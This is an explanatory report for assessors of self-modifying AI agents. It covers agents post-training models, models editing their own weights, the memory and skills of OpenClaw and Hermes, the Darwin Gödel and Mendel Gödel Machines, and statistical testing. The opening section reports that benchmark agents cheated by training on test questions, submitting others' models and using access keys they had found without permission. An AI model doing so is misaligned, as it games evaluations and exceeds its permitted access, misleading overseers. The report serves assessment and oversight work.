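Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *PostTrainBench*. Each agent received a small open model that had only been pre-trained, one benchmark to improve, and ten hours on a single high-end graphics chip. It could search the web and use any method. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the general-purpose versions released by the models' developers. Agents sometimes beat those versions on narrow tasks. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scores 67%. These results date from March 2026, several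 model releases ago, so they are better read as a lower bound on what agents can do now.

Some of the agents also cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a model that someone else had fine-tuned, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. An assessor who receives an agent-trained model should therefore check the training data for test questions and compare the weights with published models. Unauthorized use of access keys may also show up on the model provider's bill.

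The agents in PostTrainBench trained other models, so none of them modified itself. An agent that runs on open weights could apply the same skills to its own model.

### Editing another model's weights

Direct editing changes a model's weights without an optimiser. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT published a blog post on what they call weight-space programming, in which a language model reads and writes a network's weights itself. In their best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights. The smaller model often repeated itself while reasoning until it reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens (word fragments), so it never gave an answer. This happened in 85 of 96 initial responses, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the experiment.

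Astra had a Python workspace that could read and change the weights, practice math problems, and permission to run the small model up to 50 times. It traced the repetition to a signal from layers 15 and 19 of the model, and weakened that signal by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of its math answers that ran out of space fell from 93% to 33.1%. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

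Those last two percentages largely explain the first two. The small model could already solve many of the problems but rarely got as far as writing an answer. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, the MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. According to IT之家, Takehi and colleagues concluded that this kind of editing can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has but may not create a new ability.

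*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute in London, cites an outside analysis in which the gain shrank sharply under other sampling settings, the rules by which software picks each next word. If a customer could have stopped most of the looping by changing a setting, editing the weights is less impressive. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises the possibility that a model may find a useful edit by trying many and keeping what works, without understanding the weights. This hardly matters to a buyer, but it matters a good deal for predicting whether the method will work on the next fault, particularly one that is harder to test for.

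Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write small networks from scratch, and the replication by Goworek and colleagues is more informative than the original. In the replication, Astra's networks for the video game Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, compared with 517 in the original. Goworek and colleagues asked two models to translate one of these networks into ordinary Python code, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Astra had in effect devised a set of rules (work out where the ball will land, move the paddle there) and encoded them as weights. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits, which no short set of rules can do well, averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit scores 82%, and normal training about 97%.

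So far, direct editing works best when someone can describe the fault or the solution in a few sentences. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark that limits how many weights a model may change, found that models still cannot patch large language models without serious damage elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* points out that Astra is thousands of times larger than the models it edited. The experiments therefore left open whether a model could make similar edits to itself.

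### A model with access to its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) took up that question seventeen days later in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, using Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. Each session opens with a message telling the model that the weights it is about to edit are its own and that it should change them to get better at competition mathematics. The software has already run the model on 256 practice problems, and it reports to the model how many answers were right, how many ran out of space, and how many of the ones that ran out of space were repeating themselves.

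The model then works in turns, writing a short explanation and taking one action in each. It can run Python code that reads and replaces weights. It can test the original weights, the edited ones or both on practice problems. It can also read hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network calculates for each word fragment at each layer. A session allows 200 runs of code and 20 requests to run the network, and lasts about three hours.

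The Python workspace blocks code that computes gradients (the error slopes used in training), runs an optimiser, loads another model, starts a new process or uses the internet. It also blocks changes to the first and last parts of the network, which turn text into numbers and back, and changes that only multiply a whole block of weights by a constant. It blocks this scaling as a shortcut because it would act much like a change in the sampling settings.

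The model edits a copy of its weights, so the weights it runs on stay the same throughout the session. The edit affects only the test runs the model requests. At the end, the researchers' software examines whatever edit the model has left on disk. The session stops one step short of self-modification because the model never switches to the new weights. That step would be trivial to automate in a deployed system, so its absence here shouldn't reassure an assessor much.

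#### Weakening a direction

The model began its first successful edit by diagnosing the problem. In that session, 80.5% of its answers hit the 4,096-token limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop.

To find the cause, it compared its hidden states on answers that finished with those on answers that didn't. Each hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other gives an arrow between them, and $u$ is that arrow scaled to length one. A layer writes to the hidden state through output matrices, so the model can weaken what a matrix $W$ writes along the arrow:

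$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^{\mathsf T} W$$

The term $u^{\mathsf T} W$ picks out the part of the matrix's output that lies along $u$, and $\alpha$ sets what fraction of it to subtract. For example, if the original output is $(3, 4)$ and $u$ is $(1, 0)$, then $\alpha = 0.05$ changes the output to $(2.85, 4)$. The second number stays the same because the second entry of $u$ is 0.

The model first tried this at layers 56 and 48 of 64, where the two groups of answers differed most, but in its tests the edits mostly did harm. It then tried layer 8, in case the problem started earlier. It recalculated the direction there from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, removed 5% of it from the layer's two output matrices, and kept the edit after three favourable tests. On problems that had not appeared in any session, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

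In a later session, the model used the same formula for a more drastic edit, setting $\alpha$ to 5 at layer 63. This multiplies the part of the output along $u$ by $1 - \alpha = -4$, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. In the small example, the matrix would write $(-12, 4)$. Anyone who saw only the description "removed a direction" would badly misjudge the change to the weights. Accuracy reached 61.3% with this edit.

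#### Shifting a bias

The best edit was simpler. Most layers of this model use linear attention, which carries forward a running summary of the text and lets older material fade. A number called the time-step bias, which the network adds within that calculation, affects how quickly the fading happens. The model raised it by 0.5 in all 48 of these layers:

$$b \leftarrow b + 0.5$$

According to the model's account, faster fading would keep long reasoning from getting stuck. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, the largest gain in eight sessions of that design. In five of the eight, the model withdrew or found no edit worth keeping.

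The explanation is plausible, and the share of answers that ran out of space did fall, from 33.6% to 26.1%. But that 7.5-point drop is about as large as the whole gain in accuracy. As with Astra's edit of the small model, the improvement seems to come mostly from the model finishing more answers, with little sign that it learned any mathematics.

#### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed session is hard to interpret because an ordinary weakness may have no cause that an edit can remove. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by creating a fault themselves. They overwrote eight rows of one output matrix at layer 30 with random numbers spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's normal values. The damaged copy solved nothing. The model learned only that some values were corrupt, not which ones or how.

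The model first looked for the damage in the earliest layers, and its first edits failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 at layer 30 and no higher than about 162 anywhere else. The model tried capping the weights there at five times the median, but this made more answers run out of space. It then settled on a cap of 15 times the median for that matrix and 19 others from the first eleven layers. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of unseen problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

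The model correctly identified the fault at layer 30, but it made the repair less effective by also changing 19 undamaged matrices. When the researchers applied only the change at layer 30, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems, close to full recovery. When they applied only the other changes, it solved one problem out of 200. The repair also carried over to six sets of image problems that had played no part in the session, raising accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

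Fan and colleagues liken this to a sick doctor treating herself, but the comparison overstates the result, because the undamaged model did all the reasoning and only the test runs used the damaged copy. The fault was also unusually easy to spot. Random numbers with 20 or 60 times the normal spread had barely affected the model, so the researchers used a strength that happened to leave an obvious outlier. A corrupted disk might produce a fault like that, but an attacker who altered a model on purpose would presumably try to avoid leaving such an obvious sign.

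#### Smaller models

The researchers gave the same tasks to three smaller models from the same family. The table compares sessions limited to 16,384 tokens per answer.

| Weights | Code runs that failed | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 90% | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | 12% | Broke the model in every test, then withdrew the edit | Still solved nothing |
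| 9 billion | 37% | Submitted an edit that took accuracy from 47.5% to 0% | Still solved nothing |
| 27 billion | 25% | Withdrew its edit | From 0% to 33.0% |

(The second column refers to the sessions in which each model edited its own weights.)

The models failed in different ways. The smallest wrote code that almost never ran, and once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The model with 4 billion weights could use the tools. It ran 17 tests, and the edited version solved nothing in any of them, but the model kept adding changes until it had altered 240 blocks of weights. It withdrew the changes only at the end.

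The 9-billion-weight model is the most worrying case for an assessor because it submitted its edit even after writing that the changes had made things worse or had no effect. It had tested them only on problems it already got wrong, which could not reveal a loss of accuracy. In the repair task, its code printed the spread of values in each matrix. The damaged matrix's spread was about eight times as wide as any other, but the model did not comment on it.

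The 27-billion-weight model was better mainly at experimenting. It looked at evidence before making an edit and usually changed its approach when a test result was unfavorable. Fan and colleagues report much the same and describe the ability as emerging with scale. The repair results support this view. The results on the models' own weights are weaker evidence, because under the shared conditions the largest model did not improve itself either. Its gains came in sessions with a 4,096-token limit, where each test took less compute and more tests were possible, and the smaller models were never run under that limit. The evidence also comes from a single family of models, with one complete session per task for each of the smaller sizes. This is too little to conclude that a 9-billion-weight model cannot do this, or that a much larger one would do it far better.

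### Inspecting the edit

The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much an edit matters. In the repair experiment, damage to 139,264 weights, about 0.0005% of the model, destroyed its ability to answer. Astra changed a similar number in a much smaller model and raised a test score sixfold. But removing a direction can change nearly every weight in a matrix by a tiny amount, so a simple, mild edit may produce a very high count.

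A better record lists each block of weights that changed, the rule that changed it (including constants such as $\alpha$), and the size of the change relative to the block. For the layer 8 edit, the change was 0.6% in one matrix and 0.1% in the other. Direct edits are easier to record this way because the model wrote them as short programs that a person can read, whereas fine-tuning leaves only the data, the settings and many small differences. The location of a change also matters, because a shift in all 48 linear-attention layers affects every text the model processes, whatever problem prompted the change.

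The assessor should compare the files themselves, because the stored result can differ from the model's stated decision. In its first session, the 27-billion-weight model decided to withdraw its edit and wrote the code to delete it in its final message. The researchers' software did not run code in a final message, so the ten edited matrices stayed on disk. Fan and colleagues counted the edit as withdrawn and explained the discrepancy in a footnote. A deployed system that loaded whatever it found in the folder would have put the rejected edit into service.

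The assessor should next check what the model can access. To edit itself as this model did, a system must be able to read its weights, save changed ones and run the result. To use the edited weights, it must also be able to make the harness load the new file. None of this is possible through a provider's API, so this check is needed only for self-hosted models. For those, the assessor should check both the folder permissions and who can restart the model server.

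A model may be able to reach more than an experiment's official tools allow. In the first set of sessions, nothing prevented the model's code from opening other files on the machine. Fan and colleagues went through all 573 code runs and found that none had opened the record of the damage or a test problem, or opened a weight file directly. They sealed the workspace for the later sessions. Both steps are worth asking for, and checking the logs is the only way to find out afterwards whether the model opened files it wasn't meant to.

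"No training" means only that no optimiser ran. The model still got feedback. Each of the 20 permitted requests could produce up to 512 answers in the first set of sessions and 128 in the later ones, so a single session could draw on thousands of attempts at practice problems. Goworek and colleagues suspect that paying a leading model to edit a small network could well cost more than training the network from scratch.

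In the sessions on its own weights, the 27-billion-weight model chose the layer, the direction, the strength and whether to keep the result. The researchers chose the goal, graded the practice answers and pointed out the failure in the opening diagnosis. They also advised the model to study its unfinished answers, find the components responsible and test changes at several strengths. Their toolkit included one function that calculates the direction between two groups and another that applies $W - \alpha u u^{\mathsf T} W$. The layer 8 edit follows this recipe closely. The bias edit follows it less closely and is better evidence of initiative, because no ready-made function suggested changing the time-step bias. Researchers can test any such claim by removing the helper functions and seeing what the model does.

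Having another model read the edited weights is not yet a substitute for testing. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra pairs of small language models, after training one model in each pair to produce gibberish following a certain keyword. From the weights alone, Astra identified the tampered model in 10 of 10 attempts when the tampering had lasted throughout training. When the tampering consisted of a little extra training at the end, which is closer to what an assessor would face, Astra was right in 7 of 10 attempts, not clearly better than guessing. It never found the keyword or worked out what the tampered model would do.

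## Examining changes to an agent's code, tools and memory

An agent can get much better at a job while its weights stay the same. The model's answers depend on the input the harness gives it, and the harness also controls what happens when an answer fails. Wei and colleagues report an example from SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work. HarnessOpt, a program, improved the previews of each spreadsheet, the checks on the output and the agent's recovery from tool failures. With those changes and a written skill, the small model GPT-5.4-nano went from 29.9% to 77.6%. The larger GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% in the original harness.

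Most products that modify themselves do so by changing their code, tools or memory, mainly because customers who rent a model can't access its weights, and stored text and code are easier to change. Zhou and colleagues surveyed coding products and research systems, and found that the products tend to use notes, skills and harness code that people can inspect and edit.

### How notes and skills change later work

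Suppose the booking agent fixes an invoice bug, but the test still fails because the test database holds old data. The agent resets the database and the test passes. It then saves a note, "reset the test database before running invoice tests", and a week later a new session loads the note and avoids the failure. The agent has acted, received feedback, written down a lesson and retrieved it.

Each step can fail separately. The passing test is good evidence for the bug fix but weak evidence for the note, which may be true only of that one test. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent can draw too general a lesson from a successful fix, and that a failed attempt may still contain a useful diagnosis. They also describe a trade-off between adopting a lesson at once, while the problem is fresh, and waiting to check it against more cases.

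OpenClaw is a widely discussed example. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that runs on its owner's machine, uses a model such as Claude or Gemini, and takes messages through services such as Telegram. It updates its own memory, identity and skill files as it works, and the owner can edit them too.

An OpenClaw agent writes observations and session summaries into a dated file each day, and a separate file called MEMORY.md holds information meant to last. A background process that OpenClaw calls dreaming distils the daily notes into the long-term file. Fixed code first filters the notes. According to OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory*, each note must pass thresholds for its score, how often the agent has recalled it, and how varied the queries that retrieved it were. A model then merges the remaining notes into the long-term file, replaces outdated entries and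 removes duplicates. In OpenClaw's design, material from untrusted sources never reaches this stage, and the process saves a summary and a copy of the earlier text for people to review. The process also writes a diary of its work, but OpenClaw keeps diary entries out of the long-term file so that the process can't treat its own commentary as new evidence.

Two of those thresholds measure how much a note is used, not whether it is true. A wrong note about which folder holds live payments could therefore qualify for the long-term file if it came up often, in answer to many different questions.

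Hermes Agent, from the AI lab Nous Research, relies more on skills. The lab's *Hermes Agent* describes an agent that saves reusable procedures, loads them in later sessions and works with almost any model. The lab also says the agent improves its skills during use and has periodic reminders to save memories. According to CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*, a component called the Curator tracks how often the agent uses each skill, archives stale ones and suggests merging others. Lin and colleagues call OpenClaw "evolution-augmented" and Hermes "evolution-native", meaning roughly that self-modification is central to Hermes's design. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) treats neither product as capable of general changes to its own structure. That seems right for these features, because saving a better procedure for invoices, for example, doesn't change the agent's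 control logic.

The two products also differ in how a stored note reaches a later session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt when a session starts and keeps that copy fixed. It describes OpenClaw as reading memory only when the agent searches for it. That fits OpenClaw's daily notes, but according to its current documentation, the long-term file is loaded at the start of a session, as Claude Code's notes are. These products change quickly, so it's worth checking the installed version by planting a harmless note and opening a new session.

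### Accumulation and revision

Much of what these agents store is plain accumulation, which doesn't count as self-modification. OpenClaw, for example, is only accumulating text when it takes in the transcript of a finished session. But its dreaming process also replaces old entries that newer notes contradict, and this is self-modification because it changes the agent's lasting instructions in response to experience.

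Other files come from people. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the "hatching" of an OpenClaw-style agent, in which the agent asks its new owner prepared questions and sets its name, style and preferences from the answers. Online marketplaces also offer more than a million skills for these agents. A skill downloaded by the owner is not evidence that the agent can learn, even if it greatly changes the agent's behaviour.

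A quick way to tell whether an agent is learning from experience or only accumulating notes is to look for an entry it changed or removed because of something that happened. For example, it might change "invoice tests need a reset" to "invoice tests need a reset only after a failed import". If the file has only grown, the agent is more likely just accumulating notes. A deletion is weak evidence by itself, since the harness may drop the oldest notes automatically.

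Tools that an agent writes for itself are easier to judge, because an assessor can measure whether they save work. Wei and colleagues describe a plugin for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that lets the agent build tools during a task and keep them. In a simulated office, Codex had to run similar calculations on spreadsheets from different regions of a company. It built tools for looking up and summarising data in batches, which cut its tool calls on the first task from 13 to 3. The first task still took 55% longer and used 16% more tokens, because Codex had to write the tools. By the fifth task it had saved about 110,000 tokens overall, a benefit that an assessment of the first task alone would have missed. The published figures for the first task's overhead are inconsistent, so the break-even point is approximate.

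### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Adding notes or new tools leaves most of an agent's harness unchanged. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 experiment, coding agents can revise their whole program and keep the versions that still work. The first agent was deliberately crude, with a tool for running shell commands and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive of earlier agents. Zhang and colleagues wanted to favour good agents without returning to the same one every time. For an agent with benchmark score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, the weight is

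$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and the chance of selection is that weight divided by the total for all eligible agents. An agent that scores 50% and already has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to become the next parent.

The next step is to diagnose the parent's failures. In the paper's main account the parent does this itself, but in the experiments a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did it. o1 read the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It then proposed one general improvement and wrote it up as a programming task. The parent agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out that task on its own code. The assessor's record would therefore show that o1 largely chose the change and the agent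 made it. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent do both. They inspected the logs and the changes by hand and found no sign that the private tests had led to hard-coded answers.

The new version then attempts ten benchmark problems, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it enters the archive and attempts 50 more. In the SWE-bench experiment, a version that solved over 40% of those 60 problems and ranked among the top two attempted another 140. Only 51% of the new versions could still edit code and so were usable as parents.

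The second benchmark, Polyglot, was a set of programming exercises in six languages. In these tests, o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, powered the agents, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still wrote the self-edits. The experiments also included versions of the system with one element removed.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
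| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a poor edit became the basis for every later version. Keeping the archive allowed the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent to pass through two versions that scored worse than their parents. When the starting agent made all the edits, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained on SWE-bench. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the full system cost about $22,000 to run on that benchmark, while the versions without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

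These Polyglot scores come from a 50-problem sample that also guided the search. On the full benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%. On SWE-bench, the best agent nearly matched OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51% of the same 200 problems.

The changes were sensible ones that a competent programmer would recognise, and many commercial agents already had similar features. The modified agents could view selected lines of a file and replace one passage instead of the whole text. They also made several attempts at a problem, took earlier attempts into account, and used another model to pick the best result.

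The agents could not change any model's weights, the rule for choosing parents, or how the archive was managed. Zhang and colleagues also did not deploy the resulting agents in real development work. According to Wei and colleagues, an exported agent still counts as self-evolving only if its deployment includes a mechanism for further updates. If a company installed the best agent and froze its code, the agent would no longer modify itself, even though self-modification had produced it.

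### Learning from more than one failure

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failed attempt at one problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the archive but give the agent more records to compare. One new kind of edit looks for a shared weakness in an agent's records on two different problems. The other uses two agents' records on the same problem, ideally one that solved it and one that didn't. The failing agent tries to work out what the other did better and builds that into its own code, without copying the other's files.

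Comparing failures can help an editor find the faulty part of an agent's harness. Suppose a failed problem used ten parts of the harness, one of which is faulty. An editor that picked one of them at random would be right one time in ten. If a second failure has the same cause, and the two problems have only three parts in common, picking from those three would be right one time in three. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the comparison narrows the list of possible faulty parts. In a simulation where it gave no such advantage, the new system did about as well as its predecessor.

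That predecessor, HGM, chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform. Liu and colleagues ran both systems with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave each system 200 problem attempts and 24 self-edits. On a Polyglot sample of about 60 problems, the starting agent scored 50.8%, HGM reached 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the scores were 68.3%, 73.3% and 78.3%, in the same order.

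The advantage over HGM is three problems on SWE-bench, which could easily be luck, and about nine on Polyglot. But when the researchers removed the comparison between agents and kept the comparison between problems, the score fell to 74.6%, slightly below HGM, which makes neither comparison. Unless comparing problems is harmful by itself, some of these differences must be due to chance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

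Better evidence comes from problems that weren't used in the search. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and from 41.7% to 55.0% on one that covers more programming languages. HGM's agent got slightly worse on the first and barely improved on the second. So the comparisons may have led to more general changes, though repeating the experiment with several fresh runs would make this much more convincing.

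### Changing the harness and the weights together

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), released in May by the company Hexo Labs, combines the two kinds of change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as a "Feedback-Agent", which studies the full record of another agent's work. It can then rewrite that agent's harness or start a training run that changes its weights. The other agent uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the training adjusts a low-rank adapter. In all three reported tasks, Claude began with the harness and turned to training when progress stalled, using a different reinforcement learning method for each task.

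| Task | Start | After harness changes | After weight changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 191 criminal charges in Chinese cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Running time of a graphics-chip program, in microseconds (lower is better) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Restoring missing gene-activity data (1.0 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The shares of the gain that came from harness changes and from training varied widely by task. Harness changes accounted for about four-fifths of the gain on the gene data and most of it on the legal cases. They hardly affected the chip program, where training made the code about twelve times faster. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the harness shapes how an agent searches and acts, while training provides subject knowledge that no prompt or harness could supply.

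Their own results make the last part doubtful. On the gene data, the trained model's decisive contribution was two lines of code that turn negative values into zero and round the rest to whole numbers, since a cell can't contain a negative or fractional number of molecules. Anyone could have put those lines in the harness. The harness search never found them, which is a fair point in favour of training, but it doesn't show that the harness couldn't hold them.

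The legal result has a more serious problem because the training reward came from running the model's programs on the test cases themselves. The 70.1% is therefore not a score on unseen cases, and the size of the real gain from training on that task is unknown.

SIA is self-improving only if the "self" includes both models and the software that connects them. Claude chooses every change, but its own weights and instructions stay the same. Hebbar and colleagues suggest training the part that chooses between harness and weight changes. They note that another 2026 system, Hyperagents, already allows changes to the rules for editing but does not change the weights.

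When an agent's harness and weights have both changed, testing all four combinations of old and new harness with old and new weights would separate their effects. SIA's published comparison omits the old harness with the new weights. That combination matters because the model trained on work it did through one particular harness, and the behavior it learned may not carry over to a different one.

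### Reading the change line by line

Version-control software can produce a diff, a list of every line that an edit added or removed. Zhang and colleagues published the diffs for their best agents, and two of these diffs show what a careful reader can find.

One edit makes the agent retry, up to three attempts in total, if its proposed fix is empty or changes only test files. The purpose is good, since an agent shouldn't "fix" a bug by rewriting the test. But the new code counts a file as a test only if its full path begins with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". The path "booking/tests/test_invoice.py" meets none of these conditions, so if the shipping company kept its tests there, the agent could change only tests and still pass the check. The code also ignores deleted files, so it would reject a correct fix that only deleted an obsolete file. A higher benchmark score wouldn't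 reveal either fault unless the benchmark included such a case.

The other edit adds the command for replacing a single passage. Its diff shows that the agent also removed the old command for overwriting an existing file, which a description of only the new feature would have left out. The new command makes no change if the passage appears more than once, which prevents some accidents but makes certain large edits awkward.

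The same reading works for memory if somebody keeps old versions. OpenClaw saves copies of earlier text, which helps. For a product that doesn't, a nightly backup of the notes folder would be enough.

### Tracing the later decisions it affects

A one-line edit to stored text can affect every task or none, depending mainly on when the harness loads the text. A note in Hermes's memory is present in every later session. A note in one of OpenClaw's daily files matters only if the agent finds it in a search, and a skill matters only when something triggers it. Logs of searches and loaded files can show which past sessions a bad note could have influenced. To find out whether it did, someone can rerun the same tasks without the note.

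Reviewers of a code change need to search for everything that calls the changed code. For example, the retry check in the Darwin Gödel Machine is in the agent's main routine, which runs both when the agent solves a benchmark problem and when it edits itself, so the check also applies to later self-edits. Wei and colleagues warn that changes to shared context, scheduling or error recovery can change the inputs to components that nobody edited, and so disrupt them.

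### Swapping the underlying model

If a gain comes from the harness, it should persist with a different model. Assessors can test this by running the starting and revised harnesses on another model and comparing the results. The Darwin and Mendel experiments both include this test.

| Agent and benchmark | Model used in the test | Starting harness | Revised harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
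| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | o3-mini (original) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench sample | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (original) | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

The SWE-bench gains clearly carry over, although o3-mini keeps only a third of the original improvement. The Polyglot gain falls from 16.5 points to little more than one. Zhang and colleagues cite both sets of results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot figures don't support this. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the crude starting harness gave 32.0%, slightly more than 80 rounds of self-modification had achieved. The revised harness probably compensated for a weakness in o3-mini that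 Claude didn't have.

A customer who stays with o3-mini still benefits from such a gain. But the gain won't last beyond the next change of model, and the extra code may stay in the harness after it stops being useful.

The starting scores affect how the gains should be interpreted. In the crude starting harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than its predecessor and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse than the smaller Qwen model, yet these two models then gained the most. The starting harness may have limited them, in which case much of the improvement came from removing that limit. For the same reason, a high score from a new combination of harness and model means little without a baseline. Liu and colleagues report 96.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark after moving their revised harness to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but measuring the harness's contribution would require the starting harness's score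 with the same model.

The shipping company can run the swap only until the provider retires the old model. After that, nobody can test the September harness on the model that shaped it, and it becomes much harder to tell whether the harness or the model caused a change in the agent's performance.

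## Measuring whether the system improved

Before swapping models or harnesses to find which part of an agent produced a gain, evaluators need to establish that there was one. Suppose the booking agent fixed 10 of 20 old bugs in March and fixes 12 of the same 20 in September. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent could easily fix two more or two fewer bugs from one day to the next. The score could also have risen because the agent worked on those 20 bugs while writing its notes, or because it now makes three attempts at each one. A good test is designed to rule out these explanations.

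### Planning the test

The assessor should begin by writing down the question, the test problems, the number of attempts, the statistical test and the result that would count as an improvement. Fan and colleagues did this before the main evaluation of the model that edited its own weights. They also wrote the analysis code beforehand and calculated no interim results. Without such a plan, an assessor may measure accuracy, speed and cost and then report whichever improved. If an agent hasn't changed and each of three independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, at least one will show one about 14% of the time.

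A held-out test uses problems that played no part in making the change or, as people often forget, in choosing it. If a team tries ten versions on a set of bugs and keeps the best one, the winner's score on that set is no longer fair, even if the agent never saw the answers. Test problems that duplicate practice problems can also make a score unfair. Fan and colleagues set aside 1,000 maths problems and found that a few repeated practice problems. They removed the word-for-word copies from the main evaluation, and leaving out eight reworded ones as well barely changed the results. For the shipping company, bugs reported after the agent's last change would make a good held-out set, because the agent's notes can't contain them.

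The old and new versions should also be compared on the same budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes between the resources used to run the system, those used to search for improvements, and the total, including failed attempts and human work. Suppose the new booking agent makes three attempts at each bug and keeps one that passes the tests. The old agent should then get three attempts too. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of fixing a certain bug, the old agent has an 87.5% chance of fixing it at least once in three attempts, without any self-modification.

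A budget-matched baseline is a comparison system that gets the same computing budget as the self-modifying system's search but doesn't modify itself. It could be the original agent making many more attempts, or a fixed procedure that proposes changes. Chen and colleagues point out that an equal number of proposals doesn't guarantee equal computing time, so a report should specify which quantity it matched. The Darwin Gödel Machine comparisons didn't meet this standard because their costs were so unequal.

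Evaluators should repeat the whole self-modification process from the same starting point. Testing one finished agent ten times shows how much that agent's score varies, but not whether the process usually produces a good agent or did so once by luck. Their report should cover every run, including those that crashed, made the agent worse or produced nothing.

### The paired test

In a paired test, the old and new versions answer the same problems under the same conditions. Some bugs are hard for any version, and comparing the results bug by bug removes much of the variation this causes. Fan and colleagues define the test for $m$ problems with $n$ attempts at each. The grade $g_{ij}$ is 1 if attempt $j$ at problem $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, with a superscript 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one:

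$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g^{1}_{ij}-g^{0}_{ij}\right), \qquad \hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i$$

$$\text{SE}(\hat\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(d_i-\hat\delta\right)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the change in the success rate on problem $i$, and $\hat\delta$ is the average change. The standard error, SE, estimates how much that average would typically vary if the assessor repeated the test with other similar problems.

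Suppose both versions of the booking agent make four attempts at each of eight bugs:

| Bug | Old version's successes | New version's successes | Difference $d_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | +0.25 |
| C | 2 | 4 | +0.50 |
| D | 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| E | 1 | 3 | +0.50 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1.00, so the average gain is 1.00 / 8, or 12.5 percentage points. Subtracting 0.125 from each difference, squaring the results and adding them gives 0.5. The standard error is therefore

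$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{8 \times 7}} \approx 0.094$$

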